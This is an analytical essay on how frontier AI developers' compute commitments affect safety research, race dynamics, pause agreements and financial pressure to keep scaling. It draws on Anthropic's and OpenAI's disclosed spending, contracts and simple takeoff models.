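The effect on safety depends on how much the extra money speeds up capability research and safety research. Suppose AGI would take 36 months on the old budget, and that research speed rises with the square root of spending, as it does with compute in Gan's takeoff model. Ten times the money then makes capability research 3.2 times as fast, and AGI arrives in 11.4 months. If safety research speeds up just as much, researchers know as much about safety when AGI arrives as they would have without the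 extra money.

But money can't speed up all safety learning. Some of it comes from watching how models behave in use, which takes time. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If that half doesn't speed up at all, researchers know about a third less when AGI arrives.

| | Old budget | Tenfold budget, all safety learning speeds up | Tenfold budget, half speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
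| Safety spending per year | $50 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety share | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Time until AGI | 36 months | 11.4 months | 11.4 months |
| Speed of safety learning | 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Safety knowledge at arrival | 36 | 36 | 24 |

The example leaves out other developers. With several developers, one company's spending has less effect on the date of the first AGI, and the others can use any safety research it publishes. Suppose AGI is two years away and one developer doubles all its compute, including its safety compute. If this brings the first AGI forward by two months, the field has to learn about safety roughly 9% faster to make up for the lost time. Under Gan's assumptions about returns, doubling safety compute speeds up a developer's own safety learning by about a fifth. If that developer does a third of the field's safety research, the field learns about 7%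 faster, which isn't quite enough. If AGI comes forward by only one month, the field needs to learn just over 4% faster, so the 7% gain leaves it knowing more about safety when AGI arrives than it otherwise would have.

How the developer divides additional compute matters more than how it divides its compute on average. Suppose it uses 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for serving customers. If it buys 10 more and gives them all to safety research, safety compute triples and capability research gets nothing extra. If it divides the 10 in the old proportions, capability research gets 5 and safety research gets 0.5. So a large commitment could improve safety a lot while speeding up the race very little, if the developer chose to use it that way.

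### What developers give to safety

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, and that research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers a single week, relies on best-effort labels and leaves out staff, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't measure the company's total safety effort. Even so, 6% is far below the third of research and development budgets that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called for in 2024.

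*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates of how developers divide their compute spending and adds a calculation from Anthropic's accounts.

| Developer | Period | Share of compute spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
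| Anthropic | 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

The last two figures also include free users and Anthropic's internal use, so they don't show exactly how much went to research. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training at $4.1 billion, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, including staff.

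Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If 73% of that went to research (Gan's figure) and 6% of the research was on safety, safety research used roughly $390 million of compute in six months. That is about 4% of the total, but nearly as much as the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. So growth has almost certainly given Anthropic's safety researchers far more compute than they had three years ago, even if their share has fallen.

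OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In July 2023 it pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligence, and it set up a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%. The four years don't end until July 2027, and other OpenAI teams have continued to work on safety. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures showing whether it is keeping the pledge.

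Even if OpenAI keeps its pledge, the compute it promised to safety is now a small share of its total. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2023, and the pledged 20% of that is 0.04 gigawatts. That was about 2% of its capacity at the end of 2025, and would be less than 1% of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that forecasters expected by the end of 2026. These percentages may be too low, because the compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips on order. If OpenAI had instead pledged a fixed share of all future compute, the amount for safety would have grown with the company.

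Information about staff is even worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that departures had left about 16. This is one person's estimate, and it is more than two years old.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, found that safety's share of Anthropic's published research had clearly fallen. It suggests that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only on their current output might rank the two equally. But companies choose what to publish, and Anthropic may simply have started to publicize more of its work on products such as Claude Code.

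Regular disclosures could provide better figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Anthropic has some sympathy for this idea, and has called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

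Larsen and Dean show what a disclosure might look like before and after a company moves compute away from capability research. The figures in this table are examples, not data from any company.

| Use of compute | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
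| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer use that feeds back into training. In the first example, other research is about 6% of all research. This matches Anthropic's estimate for safety but isn't separate evidence for that estimate.

### Money for outside researchers

Frontier developers have also created wealth that could fund safety research elsewhere. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for health research and for "AI resilience", which includes protection against the risks of AI. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had promised to match them.

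The clearest examples of money paid to outside safety researchers are much smaller. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, launched a $10 million grant program for research on aligning superhuman AI. That is 0.04% of the $25 billion the foundation later promised. The comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation's promise covers much more than alignment and can't be spent all at once. But the promised totals are very little evidence of how much safety research these fortunes have paid for so far.

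Donors may also give to other causes. The co-founders' pledge covers their wealth in general, so much of it could go to global health, for example. Most of the wealth is in shares, which were hard to sell before Anthropic went public in November 2026. A new compute contract adds to these donations only if it makes the company more valuable.

If AGI arrives within a few years, donations will have to turn into research quickly. New researchers take years to train, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that AI agents could do part of the work. At $18,000 each, $10 million would pay for more than 500 projects of that size. People would still have to choose good problems and check the results, and there may not be enough who can do that well.

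### How much more safety work helps during a race

Gan's model of three competing developers gives a rough idea of how much safety spending can achieve if nobody slows down. It starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan then raises every developer's safety share and lets each choose again how much to spend on capability research.

| Safety share | Capability research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
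|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share fivefold reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if developers didn't respond by racing faster. They will accept a month's delay only if it removes enough danger to outweigh what they lose in the race by waiting. Once researchers know more about safety, a delay removes less danger, so developers put more compute into capability research.

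With a 25% safety share, Gan's formulas would give a 46% chance of catastrophe if capability research stayed at 50%, so racing faster cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The result is similar when safety research becomes more productive instead. A 25% improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63% if developers kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the speedup cancels 26–34% of the gain.

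The model probably exaggerates this response. Its developers put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability research, leaving none for customers, because in the model this loses them no revenue. Real companies would probably race a little less, so more of the safety benefit should remain.

The difference between 53.6% and 4.1% comes mostly from the common rule's much slower pace. Even with safety at only 5%, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.8%, because developers spend almost nothing on capability research and safety researchers have years longer to learn. This result depends on Gan's assumption that safety researchers learn as much per month in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. If they ran out of useful things to learn from existing models, the extra time would help less.

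These numbers also depend on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%, although the researchers weren't asked about an 18-month takeoff period.

In Gan's model, the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute that a developer gives to safety, not on the amount. A developer that doubles its compute and keeps its safety share at 5% therefore learns no faster, but it finishes the takeoff period 3.6 months sooner, with about 20% less safety knowledge. To finish with as much knowledge as before, it would have to raise its safety share to about 11%, which is four and a half times as much safety compute as it used before.

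If learning depended on the amount of safety compute instead, a share of about 6% would be enough. The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions, in which case a developer that doubles its compute needs to raise its safety share somewhat to avoid losing ground. Experiments on larger models take more compute, so a safety team may need more of it just to run the same tests on each new model. But more chips also let the team run tests it couldn't have run before, and plenty of safety research uses small models.

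### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A developer that wants to give safety a larger share of its chips without buying more has to take them from customers or from capability research. Gan's companion paper examines which is better. It models a regulator who wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe as much as possible, subject to a limit on how much service customers lose. The model has only one developer, so no rival can speed up in response.

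If the compute comes from customers, every new capability still arrives on schedule, but if it comes from capability research, progress slows. Slower progress gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the danger of each level for longer. Customers lose out in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research eventually stops using.

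The better choice depends on what share of all compute customers can use once the takeoff period ends. In the baseline, only customers should give up compute if that share is above 63.5%. If it is below, capability research should give up some too, because delaying the end of takeoff does customers little harm when they couldn't have used the extra chips anyway.

Taking compute only from customers, up to a limit of about two months of average customer service, could raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Under the same limit, doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. That plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and gradually returns to 5%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more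 percentage point.

Capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety research when it takes up more than 64% of the total, however much customers can use. Each percentage point taken from it then slows progress less, and customers already have so little compute that taking more from them is expensive. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 is at least 73%, so Gan concludes that the company should take the compute for more safety research from capability work, even though this slows that work. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. In 2025, when the equivalent figure was at least 62%, either source could have been the better one.

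Other assumptions can also reverse the answer, especially how much customers value an extra unit of service, so the result is not a strong reason to protect customers or to ration them. It does weaken the argument that a developer must keep expanding because its safety research would otherwise be short of chips. With safety research at 6% of its research compute, Anthropic could double that share by moving over about one sixteenth of its other research compute, without signing another contract.

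### When safety research makes models more capable

Safety research can also speed up the race directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A developer that spends more on safety could therefore bring AGI closer. It could also relabel capability research as safety research.

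Researchers call these effects capability spillovers, and they need to be large to outweigh the benefits of extra safety work. Suppose the developer with 100 units of compute buys 10 more for safety research, and each unit of safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. The 10 units would then advance capabilities as much as adding two units to the 50 already used for capability research. By Gan's formula, this would shorten an 18-month takeoff period by about a week, while safety research would have three times as much compute. Moving existing chips from capability research to safety would still slow progress, because each chip would contribute only a fifth as much to capabilities as before.

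Spillovers from safety research into capabilities are a bigger problem for anyone setting a rule. Gan tests how well a fixed split of compute works when the regulator doesn't know in advance how safety research behaves. Without spillovers, the fixed split comes within 0.15 percentage points of one chosen with full knowledge, for the two-month limit. If there are spillovers, the regulator can miss out on a reduction of up to 5.9 points. Spillovers speed up progress and leave customers with better service, so an informed regulator would have put more compute into safety.

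Proposals for measuring compute count work that is hard to classify as capability research. Larsen and Dean put anything that improves capabilities in that category, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress, though they don't worry much about projects that use little compute. They still want to exclude narrow safety work, so that companies with limits on capability research can use their remaining chips to make models safer.

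A strict definition of safety research makes it harder for a company to report a large safety share when much of the work also makes its models more capable, but it could also discourage useful safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, helps with both safety and sales, so a strict definition might count it as capability research. Under a cap on capability research, that work would compete with training the next model, and a company under commercial pressure might choose the next model. Anthropic's 6% could be higher or lower under another definition, so comparing companies' safety shares will mean little until they use the same one.

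## Whether commitments made now make it harder or easier to slow down later

A developer that has promised to pay for chips years ahead may not be free to choose its pace. Its bills could force it to keep chasing revenue, though the money and chips it has secured could also help it hold back. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the capital behind AI companies "bets on speed" and keeps them from slowing down. Part of that capital has already been spent on buildings and chips and can't be recovered, and the rest depends on the same bet.

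### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's securities filings give the most detail on what a frontier developer owes and when it can stop paying. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the main terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
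| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it never delivers |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It still owes this money if it decides to train fewer models or loses customers.

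The SpaceX agreements are much looser, because either side can leave once the non-cancelable periods end in January and March 2027. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month in May, and Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), calculated that Anthropic could be out of both agreements by the end of May 2027, and expected it to drop them before any other large contract. In exchange for this flexibility, Anthropic pays much more for short-term compute.

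Anthropic may never have to pay some of its other commitments. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in its early November filing either depends on conditions, such as a supplier getting financing or permits, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due before October 2027, so apart from the SpaceX agreements, Anthropic has little room to cut its bills in the next year.

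OpenAI hasn't published comparable terms, but it dropped the planned expansion at Abilene and says it commits money in stages. Its $856 billion plan is probably easier to shrink than Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts.

### How fixed bills create pressure

Suppose two developers each earn $70 billion a year and spend $5 billion on everything except compute. One has committed to pay its compute suppliers $40 billion a year and the other $65 billion. If slowing down costs each of them a third of its revenue, the first still makes a profit of about $2 billion a year, while the second loses about $23 billion and has to borrow, sell shares or speed up again.

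Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or quit with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums, which would reduce the mismatch between their commitments and its own.

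The argument that bills force a developer to race also assumes that revenue depends on having a leading model. There is some evidence on this from the third quarter of 2026, when Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', though he also mentions seasonal effects and customers' concerns about how Anthropic keeps their data. The company added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Revenue still rose 47% in three months, so a few months of weaker models slowed its growth without reducing its sales. Falling a year behind would presumably do much more damage.

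Anthropic also has about $223 billion in cash, counting the $131 billion it held before the public offering and its share of the proceeds. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $381 billion over the following three and a quarter years, or roughly $117 billion a year. Its costs other than compute were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

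Here is how long the money lasts if those costs stay the same and Anthropic signs no more contracts and spreads its payments evenly within each period.

| Revenue after September 2026 | When the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | Mid-2030 |
| Stays level for a year, then halves every year | Mid-2029 |
| None | About September 2028 |

If Anthropic's revenue grew about 7% a year, it could pay everything due by the end of 2030. This calculation ignores taxes, interest and any further sale of shares, and real payments will be less evenly spread. Still, the contracts alone don't force Anthropic to race in 2027. According to Ortutay, Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It could stop developing new models and still pay its suppliers for at least a couple of years by selling the old ones.

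The pressure on Anthropic therefore comes less from its existing bills than from its wish to keep growing and sign more commitments. OpenAI is probably under more pressure, because its plans depend on investors continuing to put in money. An investor who expects $350 billion of revenue in 2030 may not want to fund a company that decides to slow down.

### Lenders and shareholders

Some of Anthropic's funding depends on growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, gives $30 billion, possibly because it includes about $10 billion Google has already invested.) Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic meets targets for compute capacity. A slowdown could therefore cost Anthropic funding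 just when its revenue was falling. But the two offers total at most $35 billion, about a sixth of its cash.

Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. The interest rate is 9%, and Anthropic can add the interest to the debt instead of paying it. If it borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. The loan makes slowing down easier in the first few years and harder later.

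Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to stop a slowdown. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan (2026) highlights this warning in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Shareholders would find it hard to argue later that they did not know the company might put safety ahead of growth.

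Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff in stock. The first test came on November 30, when Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next large training run. Its shares jumped, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

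This is weak evidence that investors would accept a real slowdown. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, so the delay cost it no immediate revenue, and it probably set research back by only days. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news could have moved them. Investors may even have expected the delay to protect the business, since a serious accident would also hurt sales. The announcement did involve a real sacrifice, since Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). So investors don't seem to punish all caution, but nobody has yet seen how they respond to caution that reduces revenue.

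### Moving chips from research to customers

A developer that slows down can use chips that would otherwise sit idle to serve customers, and pay its bills with the extra sales.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that these sales could be large. In the first half of 2026, it used about $2.4 billion of compute to serve paying customers and took in $16.3 billion from them, or about $6.70 per dollar of compute. At that rate, it could have erased its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million by moving about $85 million of compute to customers, less than 1% of what it used that quarter. New sales would probably bring in less per dollar of compute than the average, but even at a quarter of that rate, moving about 3.4% of the quarter's compute would have been enough.

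Anthropic told investors that demand had historically exceeded its capacity, yet it kept most of its compute for uses other than serving customers. It presumably expected research to earn more in the long run than immediate sales would. Slowing research can therefore raise revenue this year but lower it in later years, because the company would have worse models to sell.

The chips are fairly adaptable. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", in a passage that Gan quotes, though it also warns that it could end up leasing infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. Switching chips from training to serving customers should be easier than the reverse, because a cluster with the fast links that a large training run needs can also answer customers' questions, while chips scattered across small sites can't easily run one large training job. The main cost of switching a training cluster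 to customer use is that the developer has paid for links it isn't using.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that cuts back capability research has about 2.7 times as much compute for serving customers. But customers have to want the extra service, so the effect on revenue depends on how strongly they respond to lower prices.

| Extra sales from each 1% price cut | Price cut needed to sell all the compute | Effect on revenue |
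|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 64% higher |
| 1% | 63% | None |
| 0.5% | 86% | 63% lower |

In the last case, the developer would do better to leave some chips idle. A developer whose customers are waiting for capacity, as Anthropic's have been, could sell some of the extra compute without cutting prices. But a shortage in 2026 doesn't show that customers would buy 2.7 times as much compute, and by 2028 the company will have far more to sell.

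Demand also depends on what other developers do. If one developer slows down alone, its models fall behind its rivals', and customers who pay by usage can switch within weeks. If every developer slows down, customers have nothing better to switch to, which is why Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage. Moving chips to customers is therefore a good answer to the claim that bills make an industry-wide slowdown unaffordable. It is a weaker answer for a developer acting alone, though Anthropic's cash would cover a modest loss of customers for some time.

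A large contract can make one developer's slowdown more effective, because it keeps the chips out of other developers' research. If Anthropic keeps its Google capacity and uses it to serve customers, Google can't train models on it. The SpaceX agreements are the easiest to leave, but ending them could return the most compute to a rival, because SpaceX would get the machines back and could use them for its own Grok models.

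### Compute overhang

Altman argued in 2023 that AGI would be safer if it came early, while there was less unused compute. A developer with few spare chips couldn't immediately run a huge number of copies of its new AGI or train a much stronger successor. Progress after AGI would then be more gradual, and people would have longer to adjust.

But buying more chips brings AGI sooner by enlarging the stock of chips. In the threshold model, where compute grows fivefold and methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer that doubles its compute reaches AGI about 2.4 months sooner. Its compute would have grown by only 39% in that time, so it reaches AGI with about 1.44 times (2 ÷ 1.39) the compute it would otherwise have had. A method twice as efficient would also bring AGI 2.4 months sooner, but with 28% less compute. Altman's argument therefore supports better methods, or starting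 research earlier with the same chips, more than it supports larger chip orders.

He could reply that only unused compute creates an overhang. If developers use new chips for capability research immediately, the models improve steadily and no reserve builds up. This is partly true, but most of the world's AI compute isn't running frontier research, and a developer can quickly switch its own chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI's recent history also suggests that large commitments can create an overhang by accident. If gw's explanation of OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining is right, the company had the chips before it knew how to use them.

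A deliberate slowdown could create a larger reserve of compute. Suppose all developers pause just before Gan's takeoff period, which would take 18 months with research at full speed. Their suppliers keep delivering chips under existing contracts, so compute keeps doubling every six months. When the pause ends, research starts at a faster pace than it would have before the pause.

| Length of pause | Takeoff period after the pause | Total delay |
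|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | – |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months and makes the takeoff more abrupt. If chip deliveries also stopped during the pause, the takeoff period would still take 18 months and would end a full year later. Take-or-pay contracts make it harder to stop deliveries, because the developer must pay for the chips whether or not it wants them.

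The pause can still greatly reduce the danger if safety research continues. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that both pause for 12 months. The chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 80% if they race. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7%, but this assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff period somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%.

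Gan's model leaves out the danger of sudden progress, which worried Altman. In the model, part of the hazard comes from each gain in capability, and a given gain is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. If a gain is more dangerous when it comes suddenly, because governments can't react or nobody has time to test each new AI system, then Gan's model understates the risk of letting chips pile up during a pause.

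### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Growing compute also gives a country less time to respond if its rival secretly breaks an agreement to pause. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and advances by doing its own research and copying the leader. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops and the follower carries on, there is less and less for the follower to copy, so its own research matters more as it gets closer. With research at a constant speed, it catches up after

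ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from its own research when the leader stops. Here δ is 0.106 and u is about 4.4, which gives 15.9 months. The full model gives 12 months, because the follower's research speeds up along the way.

Now suppose both countries keep the agreement for a year before the follower breaks it. The gap in capability hasn't changed, but the follower has four times as much compute. Under Gan's square-root relation between compute and research speed, its own research is twice as fast, so u is half as large and the follower catches up sooner.

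| When the follower breaks the agreement | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

An inspection system that takes ten months to notice cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Countries can respond by inspecting more often, but this costs money, and each will pay only as much as it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, until the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period of cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

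The dates depend on illustrative values that Gan chose for national gains and monitoring costs. Gan also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a serious loss. In the model, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff period first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less to gain from cheating. The fall in catch-up time depends on the assumed growth of compute but not on the assumed national gains.

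How one developer's contracts affect this window depends on the developer's country. The table concerns the follower's compute. If American companies are ahead, their orders don't help a Chinese follower catch up, and might even leave it fewer chips. But China would also have to trust that the American companies weren't secretly advancing. The more chips those companies had, the less time China would have to respond if they were. Gan assumes that this response time stays fixed at 12 months, and notes that the agreement would fail sooner if it shrank too.

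Rival companies within one country may have even less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Gan calibrated the model for countries, so this number is only a rough guide for companies, but it shows why a developer might hesitate to stop alone when its closest rival has signed equally large contracts.

### If a developer cannot pay

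A developer short of money would probably cut spending or raise funds before it missed a payment. Anthropic could give notice to SpaceX, sell more shares or rent some of its capacity to others, as xAI did with Colossus 1. But a developer in this position might also race harder. If a breakthrough could save the company, and lenders would bear much of the loss if it failed, the owners might accept risks they would have refused when its finances were sound. This may be the most dangerous effect of large commitments on a developer's pace, because the pressure to race would be greatest when the company had the least money for safety.

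Most of the chips Anthropic uses belong to other companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which keep them in their own data centers. If Anthropic defaulted, these companies could claim the money it owed them, but they would recover little if it had no cash. They would still have the chips, and could rent them to other customers or use them for their own models.

Leased chips are more complicated. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, described a separate company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported, while the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were still arranging the deal, that Broadcom would protect the lenders holding the safest debt if the chips lost too much value. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the leasing company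 would need a new customer, Broadcom could have to cover most of the loss, and other lenders could lose up to about $6 billion. Google would be an obvious customer, since it designed the chips and already runs its models on them.

In a tight market, other companies would soon use a bankrupt developer's chips, just as Meta and Nvidia reportedly took the capacity that OpenAI gave up at Abilene. Suppose the leader would have built AGI in 18 months and its closest rival, with the same compute, in 20, but the leader goes bankrupt and the rival gets half its chips. Under the threshold model, 50% more compute saves the rival 1.4 to 3 months, so it builds AGI in 17 to 18.6 months, which is close to the leader's original date and could be slightly earlier. The rival might also hire the bankrupt company's researchers or buy its models, which would save it more time.

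A default could slow progress much more if it made lenders unwilling to fund AI at all. Some suppliers already depend heavily on borrowing. Anthropic warned investors that its partners might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if they couldn't get finance, and $34.9 billion of its agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on the site. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 smaller AI cloud companies. Musk has an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with these companies for customers such as Anthropic.

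Suppose the world's compute then grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, while methods kept improving sixfold. AGI that had been 18 months away would be about 25 months away, a much larger change than in the bankruptcy example. The real delay could be longer, since developers with fewer new chips would also find new methods more slowly. But the slowdown would take time to begin, because nearly finished data centers would probably still open and fabs already under construction would still need customers.

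Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could keep building through a credit squeeze, because their combined operating cash flow still covered their capital spending in October. OpenAI and the smaller cloud companies would have more trouble. Unless the shock also reduced demand for AI at the large technology companies, a default would probably slow the growth of compute somewhat and leave a larger share of frontier research with companies that can pay for it from their other businesses.
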